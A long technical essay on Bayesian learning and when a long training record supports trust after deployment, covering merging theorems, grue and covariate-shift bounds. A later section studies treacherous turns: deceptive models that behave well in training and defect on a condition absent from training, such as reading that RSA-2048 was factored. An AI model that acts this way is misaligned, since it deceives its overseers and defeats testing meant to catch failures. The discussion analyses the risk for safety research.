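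The theorem sets no date for this agreement, which may come only after the shift. Suppose the controller is always right until traffic patterns change and always wrong afterwards. The learner assigns probability 1/2 to "no change, ever" and probability 1/2 × 1/(s(s + 1)) to a change immediately after case s, for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose the change comes immediately after case 5,000. The learner gave this possibility a positive probability, so its prior dominates the true process and the theorem holds. Yet after 5,000 successes, it assigns a probability of only about 4 in 100 million to the controller's next forecast being wrong, although that forecast is certain to be wrong. That one error reveals when the change came, and the learner's own forecasts are perfect from then on, but anyone who relied on its confidence at the moment of deployment was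 badly misled.

Even without a shift, the rate of merging varies widely. QuantEcon drew 80 coins at random from the sceptic's prior and tracked the distance between the sceptic and the optimist on each. The average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and still 0.30 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins with a chance of heads below 0.004, which the optimist had thought very unlikely.

The distance need not shrink steadily either. In a small QuantEcon example with five possible worlds, it starts at 0.2 and the first observation raises it to 0.23 on average. For a single event the effect can be much larger. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* describes two people who give a hypothesis G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Both regard a coin as fair and unrelated to G, so both give probability 1/2 to the event that the coin lands heads if and only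 if G is true. When they see the coin land heads, both update correctly, and their probabilities for that event move from 1/2 to 0.1 and 0.9.

### A coin that the learner never fully predicts

A learner can fail to dominate the truth even when its prior seems to rule nothing out. Suppose a coin has a 0.3 chance of heads on every toss and the learner has a uniform prior over all chances between 0 and 1. Let A be the event that the proportion of heads tends to exactly 0.3. By the law of large numbers, A has probability 1 under the true process. The learner gives A probability 0, because its uniform prior gives probability 0 to the chance of heads being exactly 0.3. Both probabilities stay the same after any finite number of tosses, so d_n is always 1.

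The learner still forecasts the next toss very accurately. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, it gives heads a probability of 301/1,002, or about 0.3004. Its forecast converges to 0.3 with probability 1 under the true process.

Strong merging fails here because domination is necessary as well as sufficient. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, gives a short proof of this converse, which he credits to Kalai and Lehrer (1994). The proof assumes that the learner gives positive probability to every finite record that the true process can produce. Suppose some event has probability 0 for the learner and probability ε > 0 under the truth. The learner's probability for the event stays at 0 whatever it observes. The true conditional probability may vary, but its average stays ε. The average distance between the forecasts is therefore at least ε at every stage, so the distance cannot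 tend to 0 with probability 1.

The failure can also be seen in the likelihood ratio. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the record is about 28 times as probable under the true process as under the learner's predictions. If the proportion of heads stays at 0.3, this ratio grows roughly as the square root of the number of tosses, reaching about 870 after a million. It never settles at a finite value, so the proof's argument does not apply.

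### Weak merging

Kalai and Lehrer's paper also studies a weaker kind of agreement, called weak merging, in which the forecasts need to become close to the truth only for the next case, or for the next m cases for any fixed m. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) separately treats a still looser version, "almost weak merging", which allows increasingly rare exceptions. The learner watching the coin merges weakly with the truth but never strongly.

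How much the difference matters depends on how far ahead one needs to predict. The table gives the approximate distance, after 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, between the learner's forecast and the true process over future stretches of different lengths.

| Stretch of future tosses | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Next toss | 0.0004 |
| Next 100 | 0.02 |
| Next 1,000 | 0.17 |
| Next 10,000 | 0.52 |
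| Next 100,000 | 0.80 |
| All future tosses | 1 |

After 1,000 tosses, the learner is still unsure of the coin's chance of heads by about 0.014 either way. Over the next hundred tosses, luck alone typically moves the proportion of heads by about 0.046, which largely hides the learner's uncertainty. Over 100,000 tosses, luck moves it by only about 0.0014, a tenth of the learner's uncertainty, so the learner's forecast is far too spread out. The forecast's distance from the truth depends on the length of the future stretch relative to the length of the training record. With ten times as much training, the learner could forecast ten times as far ahead at the same distance from the truth.

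If the city plans to use the controller for a fixed number of forecasts and then test it again, weak merging may be enough, provided training is long compared with the period of use. If the controller will run indefinitely, Bayesian predictions can agree closely with the truth about each next case and still disagree completely with it about whether the controller will ever fail.

Weak merging also protects less against shifts than its definition might suggest. In the example of a change after case 5,000, the learner's forecasts for the next 100 cases are almost perfect up to case 4,900 and almost completely wrong just before the change. Weak merging allows this because it only concerns the long run, and this learner satisfies it by adapting after the change.

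### Which processes a learner dominates

The simplest way to guarantee domination is to put the true process on a list. Suppose the learner considers processes Q1, Q2, Q3 and so on, gives them positive prior probabilities w1, w2, w3 and so on that add up to 1, and averages their predictions accordingly. For every event A,

P(A) = w1 Q1(A) + w2 Q2(A) + w3 Q3(A) + ... ≥ wi Qi(A).

If Qi gives A positive probability, so does P. The learner therefore dominates every process on the list, and the likelihood ratio of Qi to P is at most 1/wi. Realizability is the assumption that the true process is on such a list with positive probability. Leike assumes throughout his thesis that the data come from an unknown member of a known countable class. In games between several learners, he uses the term "grain of truth" for a learner's prior giving positive probability to the other players' actual strategies.

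The argument works for any countable list, finite or infinite, and its members can be as irregular as we like. One might describe a controller that fails on the first rainy Saturday after installation. But the argument doesn't extend to a uniform prior over all chances between 0 and 1, because that mixture has uncountably many members, each with weight 0, which makes the inequality trivial. QuantEcon notes that for independent draws from a family in which different parameter values give different distributions, the learner dominates the truth only if its prior gives the exact true value a positive probability.

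Outside such families, a learner can dominate processes that are not among its hypotheses. Suppose it is certain that a series of measurements are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, but the mean of measurement m is actually 1/m. The learner's only hypothesis is false, yet it still dominates the true process. By a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which QuantEcon explains, domination holds here exactly when the squares of the true means have a finite sum, as the squares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. If the mean of measurement m were 1/√m instead, the squares would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have an infinite sum. The learner would then not dominate the truth, even though the means would still approach 0 and its forecasts for the next measurement would still become accurate.

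For deployment, the practical difference is between temporary and lasting changes. If the mean moves to 0.5 for a thousand measurements and then returns to 0, the sum is finite and the learner's forecasts merge with the truth, because the true mean is again the one it predicts. If the mean moves to 0.5 permanently, the sum is infinite. The learner keeps predicting a mean of 0 because it has no other hypothesis, so its forecasts are wrong even about the next measurement.

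### Partial domination

Sometimes the learner allows for only some of what the true process might do. Suppose the shopping centre near the junction will attract either local shoppers, with probability 0.7, or long-distance coaches, with probability 0.3. The learner's hypotheses include the exact traffic process that local shoppers would produce, but not the one that coaches would produce, and its measure gives probability 0 to the long-run traffic patterns that coaches would create. But the measure gives positive probability to every finite record, so the learner will never see a record it had considered impossible.

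Nielsen and Stewart prove a general result, the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Any measure Q splits into a part that P dominates, with weight δ, and a part concentrated on an event to which P gives probability 0, with weight 1 − δ. If P gives positive probability to every finite record that Q does, then under Q the distance between P's and Q's forecasts tends to 0 with probability δ and to 1 with probability 1 − δ. The probability that it settles at an intermediate value or oscillates forever is therefore 0. At the junction, δ is 0.7, so the learner merges with the truth with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 the distance between them tends to its maximum of 1.

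The proof treats Q as if a biased coin toss chose between the two parts. If the toss selects the part that P dominates, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. If it selects the other part, the actual sequence lies in an event to which P assigns probability 0, and conditioning can never raise that probability.

Nielsen and Stewart use their result to argue that rational people who share all their evidence need not end up agreeing. They hold that rationality does not require domination, because no single measure dominates all others when the space of possibilities is large enough, and coherence gives no reason to prefer one measure over another. They add that domination is a poor guide to how close two opinions are. It fails if one person gives an event probability 0 and the other gives it one in a million, but it can hold if the two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99.

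The first of these arguments is convincing. Their own law somewhat weakens the second, because if domination fails only because of a one-in-a-million event, the probability of polarizing is only one in a million. Polarization can also be milder than it sounds. The learner with the uniform prior polarizes with the true coin by this definition, since their distance is always 1, but its forecasts for the next toss become arbitrarily accurate.

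### Betting against two forecasters

Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a version of the theorem without assuming that there is a true probability measure or making any assumption about which events have probability 0. Before each observation, two forecasters announce probabilities for the entire future. A gambler called Sceptic starts with one unit of money against each forecaster and bets at that forecaster's odds. Vovk shows that Sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the distance between the forecasts tends to 0 or Sceptic's capital against at least one forecaster grows without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

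The strategy exploits any large enough disagreement between the forecasters. Suppose one always gives heads a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.75. Sceptic bets against each on the outcome that the other thinks more likely, with payoffs proportional to the square root of the ratio of their probabilities. If the coin lands heads, Sceptic's capital is multiplied by about 1.77 against the first forecaster and 0.71 against the second. If it lands tails, the multipliers are about 0.67 and 1.87. Each bet is fair by the odds of the forecaster who accepts it, but the product of the two multipliers is about 1.25 whichever way the coin lands. After 100 tosses, whatever the results, at least one of Sceptic's two capitals must therefore exceed 85,000 times its starting value. When forecasts change over time, the strategy looks far enough ahead to find a stretch of observations on which the forecasters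 clearly disagree, and bets on that stretch.

This result doesn't show which forecaster will be discredited, and both could be. If one forecaster knows that the coin's chance of heads is 0.3 and the other has a uniform prior, their distance is always 1, so Sceptic must eventually discredit at least one of them. With probability 1 it will be only the second, because unlimited gains against correct probabilities have probability 0. But this can take a long time. A gambler who bets against the uniform prior using the true probabilities has capital equal to the likelihood ratio, which was only about 28 after 1,000 tosses. Vovk's theorem describes only the limit and gives no numbers for finite records, which he calls a big disadvantage inherited from the original theorem.

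### Merging without countable additivity

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem can fail for a learner whose probabilities are only finitely additive. Pomatto and colleagues give an example in which the learner believes that a process may change at an unknown date. In a version with a coin, the learner gives probability 1/2 to the coin being fair forever, and 1/2 to it being fair up to some date and landing tails every time after that. But the learner gives probability 0 to the change happening on any particular date.

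Suppose the coin stays fair forever. The learner gave the truth a prior probability of 1/2, so the learner's prior dominates the true process, even under the stricter definition that Pomatto and colleagues use for finitely additive measures. But every finite record is as probable under "the change is still to come" as under "no change, ever". The learner's probability that heads will appear infinitely often therefore stays at 1/2, as with the undated failure described earlier. The true probability is 1, so the distance between the learner's predictions and the truth never falls below 1/2.

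Merging does not strictly require countable additivity, however. Pomatto and colleagues prove that a learner merges with every process it dominates exactly when its measure is not a mixture of two different measures that agree on all finite records. (Their definition of merging requires only that the probability of a large distance tends to 0 under Q, which is slightly weaker than convergence with probability 1.) The learner in the example fails this condition because its measure is such a mixture. Every countably additive measure satisfies the condition, as do many that are only finitely additive.

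For any fixed number of future tosses, the learner in the example gives exactly the right probabilities from the start. Its forecasts would satisfy an engineer who knew how long the deployment would last, even though no amount of evidence could make the learner agree with the truth about whether the coin will stay fair forever.

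## Why can a long training run leave a change at deployment untested?

The theorems of Lévy, Doob, and Blackwell and Dubins all concern a record that grows forever. An engineer has to stop recording at some point and install the controller. The record up to then can support a view about deployment only if the learner's hypotheses about deployment also differ over training. For two hypotheses H1 and H2 and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

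P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) = [P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)].

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(E|H1)/P(E|H2). If H1 and H2 agree on the probability of every possible training record, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and training never changes the odds. "The controller never errs" and "the controller never errs until the city installs it, and always errs afterwards" are two such hypotheses. A long run of correct forecasts may rule out many other hypotheses and so make both of these more probable, but the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

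As we saw, a learner that gives an exceptionless law H a positive prior has the posterior P(H)/P(E_n) after n successes, and this tends to 1. The result relied on E_n eventually covering every case to which the law applies. Suppose instead that E_n covers training cases only. Let T be the claim that every case under training conditions conforms, however long training lasts, and let D be the claim that every case in deployment conforms. Then

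P(D|E_n) = P(D and E_n) / P(E_n),

which tends to P(D and T)/P(T), or P(D|T), provided P(T) is positive. So the learner's confidence about deployment tends to a number that the prior fixed before training began, the probability of D on the supposition that T is true. For example, suppose the prior gives 0.9 to "never breaks", 0.05 to a break at some date in training and 0.05 to a break at deployment. With enough training, the learner becomes certain of T. Its confidence in D rises from 0.9 to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947, and then stops.

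### When untestable hypotheses seem to gain support

Statisticians face the same difficulty when the data cannot determine the quantity they want to know. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, divides the unknowns into φ, which determines the distribution of the data, and λ, which does not affect that distribution once φ is known. For any dataset, the posterior distribution of λ given φ is therefore the same as its prior distribution given φ.

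His example is an HIV survey in which 787 people gave blood: 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive, and 36 had missing results. The share of positives in the sample could be anywhere from 6.6 per cent, if none of the missing results was positive, to 11.2 per cent, if all of them were. Suppose a learner has a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on the proportion of positives among the missing results, independent of everything else. Its posterior for that proportion will stay uniform however much more data of the same kind it gets. Deployment cases are like the missing results, except that all of them are missing until the controller is in use.

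In this example, the learner can also become more confident in an assumption that the survey cannot test. Many analysts assume that results go missing at random, so that missing results are positive as often as the others. A learner that starts with probability 0.5 on this assumption, and 0.5 on an alternative without it, finishes with 0.789 on the assumption. This happens because the two hypotheses came with different priors about the share of results that go missing, which the survey does reveal. The alternative's prior favoured shares near one half, while the assumption's prior was even over all shares. Since few results were missing, the assumption gained probability, although nobody had learned anything about the missing results. The gain is limited, because as the survey grows, the factor by which the odds change tends to 1/(6p(1 − p)), where p is the long-run share of missing results.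 This limit is about 3.8 when p is 4.6 per cent, and it is never below two thirds, so no amount of data could refute the assumption.

For the controller, "breaks at deployment" can therefore lose probability during training, but only to the extent that the learner expected such controllers to behave differently in training from ones that never break. Suppose the learner thinks that half of the controllers that break at deployment are carelessly built and would also make occasional errors in training. A long perfect record eliminates that half. If "never breaks" began at 0.9 and "breaks at deployment" at 0.1, their relative weights are now 0.9 and 0.05, and the learner's confidence in "never breaks" is again 0.947. The other half, which perform perfectly until deployment, remain as probable relative to "never breaks" as they were at the start.

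### Three priors over breaks

Much therefore depends on when the learner thinks a break (the first case that violates the regularity) could come. The three priors below are illustrations with invented numbers.

The first learner believes that any break has a fixed date, meaning a particular case among the first 1,000. It gives probability 0.9 to "never breaks" and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the 1,000 dates, so each has probability 0.0001. After 900 conforming cases, 100 dates remain, with a total prior probability of 0.01, so the probability of "never breaks" is 0.9/0.91, or 0.989. After 1,000 conforming cases, it is 1. Before then, the learner's confidence that the next case will conform falls slightly. The probability of an immediate break rises from 0.0001 at the start to 0.00011 after 900 cases, because ruling out the earlier dates raises the probability of every remaining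 hypothesis, including a break at the next case.

This learner grows much more confident because all the dates on which it thinks a break is possible fall within training. If it had spread the same 0.1 probability over a million dates, 900 successes would have raised its confidence in "never breaks" only from 0.9 to 0.9001.

The next learner also gives 0.9 to "never breaks", but puts the other 0.1 on "breaks at deployment". Both hypotheses predict every training success with certainty, so its confidence in "never breaks" stays at 0.9 whether it sees ten successes or ten million. The first case in deployment shows which hypothesis is true. Postponing deployment to collect more training data doesn't change this confidence, because the second hypothesis places the break at deployment, whenever that happens.

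Suppose a learner is certain that every step carries a 0.001 risk of a break, independently of what happened before. The probability that the next 1,000 steps pass without a break is then 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. This stays the same after a million successful steps, because the learner is already certain of the risk and successes don't change its estimate. It is always 99.9 per cent confident that the next step will succeed, but it gives a run of 10,000 further successes a probability of less than 1 in 20,000. Laplace's learner does grow more confident of long runs, because it starts out not knowing the risk and lowers its estimate as successes accumulate.

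The table shows the probability that the next 1,000 cases all conform, if the city deploys the controller after n conforming cases.

| Prior | n = 0 | n = 500 | n = 900 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated breaks within 1,000 cases | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.989 | 1 | 1 |
| Break at deployment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Known risk of 0.001 per step | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

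All three learners are coherent and see the same record, but they disagree about what could cause a break. The dated prior fits a component that wears out at an unknown age, and the constant risk fits a random hardware fault of known frequency. A controller that has only dealt with light traffic and is about to encounter shoppers is closest to the learner whose prior puts the possible break at deployment.

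### Counting changes instead of cases

Training would bear on that fear if the conditions had changed during training too. Suppose that in the training months the school holidays emptied the morning roads, a burst water main closed one approach, and a new bus route opened. The forecasts stayed correct each time. The learner can now treat each change of conditions as a single trial, which the regularity either survives or does not. If it regards the changes as exchangeable, deployment included, and spreads its prior evenly over the unknown chance of survival, Laplace's rule applies to changes. After k survived changes and no failures, the probability of surviving the next one is

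(k + 1)/(k + 2).

After three survived changes, the probability that the regularity survives the next one is 0.8. It takes eight survived changes to reach 0.9 and 98 to reach 0.99. The number of forecasts between changes, whether thirty or thirty thousand, makes no difference as long as there were enough to establish that the regularity survived. A long training record can therefore contain very few changes that test whether the regularity persists. Deployment may also bring more than one change. After three survived changes, the probability of surviving the next two is 4/6, or 0.67.

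With so few trials, the prior strongly affects the estimate. A learner that starts out thinking most changes are harmless might reason as if it had already seen the regularity survive eight changes. After the three real survivals, it would give the regularity a probability of 12/13, or 0.92, of surviving the next change, instead of 0.8. Three changes are too few to make the difference between two such priors negligible, as thousands of ordinary successes would.

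The judgement that the changes are exchangeable needs more scrutiny than the arithmetic, partly because the changes may differ in size. If no change in training altered the volume of traffic by more than a fifth, and the shopping centre adds three fifths, the new change is not just another member of the series. It resembles the enormous unchecked number in the Goldbach example.

It is also unclear what counts as one change. Ten rainy days might be ten changes or one. The probability that the controller copes with the next change is 11/12, or 0.92, if they count as ten, and 2/3 if they count as one. If the controller copes with rain on the first day, it will probably cope on the other nine for the same reason, so a count of one is more accurate when the next change is a shopping centre.

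Then there are repairs. Suppose the controller met ten changes, failed at four of them, and its engineers retrained it each time until it coped. They can truthfully report that it now handles all ten, which would give 0.92 for the next. But deployment will be a first encounter, and at first encounters the controller succeeded six times out of ten. The corresponding estimate is 7/12, or 0.58. (Even this ignores that retraining may have made it better at changes in general, in which case the ten first encounters are not exchangeable with each other.)

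A learner can sometimes use its record to test whether changes are exchangeable. Suppose three of twenty changes caused failures, and they were the three largest. If the changes were exchangeable, so that size made no difference, the failures would fall on the three largest with probability 1/1,140, so this pattern is good evidence that size matters. A perfect record can't be tested this way, because twenty successes look the same in any order. The learner would need a finer measurement than success or failure. Suppose the controller predicts how many seconds a queue will take to clear, and in five changes of increasing size its predictions were off by 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 seconds, though every forecast about the next minute was correct. If size were irrelevant, five unequal errors would appear in this order with probability 1/120, so the trend is a reason to worry about a sixth, much larger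 change.

No check of this kind can test the hypothesis that the controller survives every change in training but fails at the change to deployment. That hypothesis and "survives every change" fit the training record equally well, so their odds remain at the prior odds, just as they did when the learner was counting cases. Suppose the learner gives probability 0.1 to the controller failing at deployment in this way, whatever happened before, and otherwise treats deployment as one more exchangeable change. After the controller has survived k changes, the learner's probability that it will survive deployment is 0.9 × (k + 1)/(k + 2), which stays below 0.9 however large k is.

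Randomisation can justify assuming exchangeability even when inspection can't. Suppose the city chooses eleven of its forty junctions by lot, tries the controller at ten of them and then deploys it at the eleventh. The random choice makes the eleven exchangeable, however much the junctions differ. If exactly one of them fails, it is equally likely to be any of the eleven. The probability that all ten trials succeed and the eleventh junction fails is therefore at most 1/11, and this bound requires no prior. The argument covers differences between junctions, but not differences between trial and deployment unless the trials reproduce the conditions of use.

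### Grue

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" concerns the same pair of hypotheses in a more general form. In *Again With the Grue!*, Roberts (2014) picks a future time T and calls a thing "grue" if it is green and observed before T, or blue and not observed before T. Every emerald observed so far is green, and therefore also grue. If these observations support "all emeralds are green", they also seem to support "all emeralds are grue", which implies that emeralds first observed after T will be blue. Schwarz's "blight" ravens, discussed earlier, are a variant of this riddle.

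For a Bayesian, the observations make both hypotheses more probable. Suppose a learner gives "all green" a prior of 0.5, "all grue" a prior of 0.001, and the rest to hypotheses that the observations will eliminate. After a long run of green emeralds, "all green" has a probability of 0.998 and "all grue" 0.002. Each has roughly doubled, so the odds between them are still 500 to 1. The learner confidently expects green emeralds after T, but its preference for green over grue comes entirely from its prior.

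If T is the moment of deployment, "correct" corresponds to green, and "correct before deployment and wrong after" corresponds to grue. Whether a prior that favours simple properties favours the first over the second depends on the language in which we measure simplicity. Goodman showed this by introducing "bleen", which describes a thing that is blue and observed before T, or green and not observed before T. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if observed before T, and otherwise bleen".

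Roberts thinks the fault is not in the predicate. He builds on D. C. Williams's 1947 argument, which derives induction from the "statistical syllogism", the rule that if most Fs are G and x is an F, then x is probably G. Williams applied this to samples. Most large samples from a population have nearly the same make-up as the population, so a given large sample probably does too. Further information can undermine the inference. If most Swedes are socialists, Petersen the Swede is probably one, but not if we also know that he belongs to the Stockholm Ayn Rand Society. Roberts holds that, in general, the inference fails when we are justified in judging that x is less likely to be G than some other Fs are.

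People have long disagreed about how much one must know before drawing such an inference. On the stricter view, x must have been chosen at random. Roberts sides with the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who requires only that we know nothing suggesting that x is unusual. In his example, a cat approaches him in the street, and he scratches it behind the ears because most cats like that. The mere possibility that he is in a neighbourhood of disturbed cats is no reason to hold back.

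This seems right about the cat, but the engineer is in a worse position than someone with only a bare possibility to consider, because the engineer knows that the training sample includes no deployment cases. If the engineer also has grounds for thinking that forecasts are less reliable among shoppers, Roberts's condition blocks the inference from training to deployment. If there are no such grounds, a follower of Kyburg may draw the inference and a stricter philosopher may refuse to. The number of successes in training can't settle their disagreement.

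The two cases also differ in that nothing happens to emeralds at T. No process connects that arbitrary date with their colour, so hardly anyone takes grue seriously as a hypothesis about them. Deployment, however, has real effects. New drivers arrive, the controller's own signals begin to alter the traffic it forecasts, and the engineers watch less closely. So the usual grounds for giving grue a negligible prior do not carry over to "breaks at deployment", even though the two hypotheses have the same logical form.

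### A date of agreement that comes too late

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have argued about breaks of this kind. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 forum post, discusses "mesa-optimizers", learned models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. One danger it lists is a "treacherous turn", in which a mesa-optimizer appears to perform well in training but, after deployment, competently pursues goals that nobody wanted. The definition does not require that the model set out to deceive anyone.

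The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen has remarked that a general theorem limits this worry. The theorem applies to a predictor that always relies on its single most probable hypothesis, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis. If the predictor gives the true hypothesis a positive prior probability, then after enough observations its probabilities for all events, including those in the distant future, will be arbitrarily close to the true ones.

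In *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, Hutter (2009) proves the theorem for any countable list of hypotheses that includes the true process. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem already covered a learner that averages over the whole list, but a MAP predictor keeps only one hypothesis at a time, and the proof is harder. The predictor can switch forever between two hypotheses, provided their predictions become indistinguishable. Both theorems cover processes that change over time.

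The theorem also sets no time by which agreement must occur. Hutter gives a simpler version of the earlier example, where the change came after case 5,000. The list contains only an endless run of ones and the truth, which is a run of n ones followed by zeros forever. If the endless run has the higher prior, the MAP predictor relies on it until the first zero refutes it. The theorem holds however large n is.

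If training ends after n cases, the MAP predictor comes to agree with the truth one case into deployment. Until then, it is as wrong about the future as possible. A learner that averages over the two hypotheses, with 0.9 on the endless run and 0.1 on the truth, does only slightly better, since its distance from the truth is 0.9. But it does assign a 10 per cent chance to failure, while the MAP predictor assigns none.

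Under the theorem, each true process on the list has a date after which the predictor is accurate, but no single date is guaranteed to work for all of them. A change at deployment can therefore go untested without contradicting the theorem, because an engineer has to choose the length of training without knowing the process. If a break comes at a fixed case, say the 5,000th, a long enough training run will go past it. If deployment itself causes the break, each length of training goes with a different true sequence, and in every one of them the date falls just after training ends.

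A late correction also requires a predictor that is still learning. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests recording how a group of people respond at a computer, taking the MAP estimate of their policy from a set that includes the true one, and freezing that estimate "once we're satisfied". Freezing saves computation because the system can stop tracking rival hypotheses. But if the freeze comes before the date of agreement, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. In Hutter's example, a predictor frozen after n ones would keep predicting ones forever.

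### The dispute over realizability

Imitation also reverses the roles in the example. The people being imitated may behave the same way before and after deployment, while the system's hypothesis about them predicts a change. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.4 and a rival has 0.6, and the two make the same predictions throughout training but different ones at deployment. A MAP predictor will act on the rival throughout training, with perfect results, and still be acting on it when deployment begins.

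Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presents a method for imitating a human demonstrator safely, partly by asking the demonstrator for help. The method assumes realizability for its models of the demonstrator. In the comments, two readers argued over what this assumption achieves. One suggested training a predictor on synthetic environments drawn from a prior that favours simple ones, with no access to the real world. If the real environment is a draw from the same prior, the predictor cannot distinguish training from deployment, so it cannot behave well in one and badly in the other. If it ran without failure in n synthetic environments, each for as long as the planned deployment, the probability of failure would fall to roughly 1/n.

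The other reader, the critic, replied that realizability offers little reassurance. Even if the true model has a positive prior, a deceptive model that looks the same in training may have a larger one. The critic also doubted that anyone could keep a useful system from working out its situation. Text from the internet reveals details such as the year and whether anyone has yet factored RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge to mathematicians. A model could wait to misbehave until it reads that someone has factored the number. Its trainers cannot simulate this event in training because they cannot produce the factors.

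The critic conceded that training might deal with a model that misbehaves at random, but not with one that misbehaves only under a certain condition. The priors over breaks support this distinction. If random misbehaviour has an unknown rate, each clean run is evidence that the rate is low. But if the condition never occurs in training, clean runs don't change the odds that the model will misbehave when it does occur.

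The two turned out to be using "realizability" in different senses. The critic meant that the true environment has positive prior probability. The proposer meant something closer to the true environment being drawn from the prior, so that guarantees weaken as that environment's prior probability gets smaller. The critic accepted that the argument holds under the proposer's assumption but questioned whether the assumption was practical.

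Both were right given their own assumptions. The merging theorems require only a positive prior, and under such a prior agreement may come only after deployment. If deployment is drawn from the same distribution as the training environments, it is exchangeable with them, and Laplace's rule for changes gives the proposer's figure of 1/n, up to a small correction. The proposer's plan is in effect the lottery over junctions, with synthetic worlds in place of junctions.

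Getting from the first assumption to the second has a price, which a short calculation reveals. Let w be the prior probability of the true environment, f the probability that the predictor fails there, and F its average probability of failure over all environments, weighted by the prior. The true environment contributes w × f to that average, so F is at least w × f, and therefore

f ≤ F/w.

Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of one in a million. To guarantee that the predictor's failure probability there is at most 1 per cent, we need an average failure rate of at most one in 100 million, which takes something like 100 million clean synthetic runs. After only a thousand clean runs, the bound F/w would be about 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The real world, described in any detail, surely has a prior probability far smaller than one in a million.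 Anyone who relies on the proposer's argument must therefore believe that the real environment is typical of the prior, so that the average applies to it, and not just that its prior probability is positive.

If that belief is unwarranted, the prior odds between the true model and its deceptive rivals matter again. Another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* wrote that the whole approach fails if treacherous models are too probable relative to the correct one. Cohen replied that early observations quickly eliminate most of the models that began with a higher prior than the truth, because most of them predict the wrong thing. Once only capable models remain, the true model's probability depends on how its prior compares with that of the treacherous ones. That probability is higher than the true model's initial prior, which may be astronomically small, but evidence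 from training can't raise it further if the treacherous models predict correctly until training is over.

The commenters disagreed about the size of the ratio. Treacherous hypotheses look strange and there may be few of them, since each has to specify a departure from ordinary behaviour and an occasion for it. But the critic offered a toy model in which deceptive models are simple to specify. An honest model has to contain the whole intended objective, which may be complicated, while a deceptive model can contain almost any goal, however simple, because a capable planner with any such goal will work out that it should behave well during training. The toy model leaves out the added complexity of representing the training process well enough to plan around it, though a capable system might need that knowledge anyway. Nobody in the exchange measured either quantity.

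How the learner uses its hypotheses also matters. Suppose the truth has probability 0.4 and sixty treacherous models have 0.01 each, and all of them agree with the truth throughout training. A MAP predictor uses only the most probable model, which here is the true one, so it behaves well in deployment. A learner that averages over the models gives the true one a weight of only 0.4, so its predictions may be badly wrong if the other sixty depart from it together. If a single treacherous model has probability 0.6 instead, the averaging learner is in the same position, but the MAP predictor relies entirely on the wrong model. In both cases, more training of the same kind would not change these probabilities.

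## What can be inferred about inputs and actions that training never included?

More training of the same kind does help when deployment has the same inputs in different proportions. Suppose the controller has an expected error rate of 0.1 per cent on training inputs, no input is more than 50 times as frequent in deployment as in training, and the rule relating inputs to outcomes stays the same. Its expected error rate in deployment is then at most 50 × 0.1 per cent, or 5 per cent.

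To see why, let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of input x in training and in deployment, and let e(x) be the probability that the controller errs on x. If the rule doesn't change and nobody alters the controller, e(x) is the same in both periods. The density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures how much more common x becomes. If r(x) never exceeds c, then

Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) r(x) e(x) ≤ c × Σ p(x) e(x).

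The left-hand side is the deployment error, and the sum on the right is the training error. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses a general form of the equality, and the inequality follows in one step.

The bound is exact when all the errors fall on the inputs that become more common. Suppose 1 per cent of training hours have heavy traffic, and the controller gets a tenth of its forecasts wrong in heavy traffic and none wrong in light traffic. Its training error is 0.1 per cent. If half the deployment hours have heavy traffic, the ratio for heavy traffic is 50 and the deployment error is 5 per cent. If the same training error were spread evenly across all traffic, the deployment error would stay at 0.1 per cent.

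The same bound applies to a coherent learner's expectations. After 1,000 correct forecasts on independent training inputs, Laplace's learner expects an error rate of 1/1,002 on inputs of that kind. If it is certain that the rule will stay the same and that no ratio exceeds 50, it must expect an error rate of at most about 5 per cent in deployment. After 50,000 correct forecasts, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. A long record supports trust after a shift in this case because the learner's assumptions rule out failures that could appear only in deployment.

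### When the ratio is uncertain or unbounded

Importance weighting, a common correction for covariate shift, multiplies the loss on each training case by the density ratio r(x), so that the weighted average estimates the deployment error. Engineers seldom know this ratio exactly. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper bound or that it is unbounded but known exactly.

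A mistake in the estimated ratio carries over to the estimated deployment error. Suppose the engineer expects heavy traffic in 30 per cent of deployment hours when the true figure is 50. Weighting the training errors above then gives an estimate of 3 per cent instead of 5. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* proves two limits on how far off the estimate can be. If the loss is at most 1, the first limit is the average absolute error in the ratio over training inputs, which here is 40 percentage points. The second is the root mean square of the ratio's error multiplied by that of the loss, which here is only 6.4 points. The second is tighter because errors were rare in training, which makes the root mean square of the loss small.

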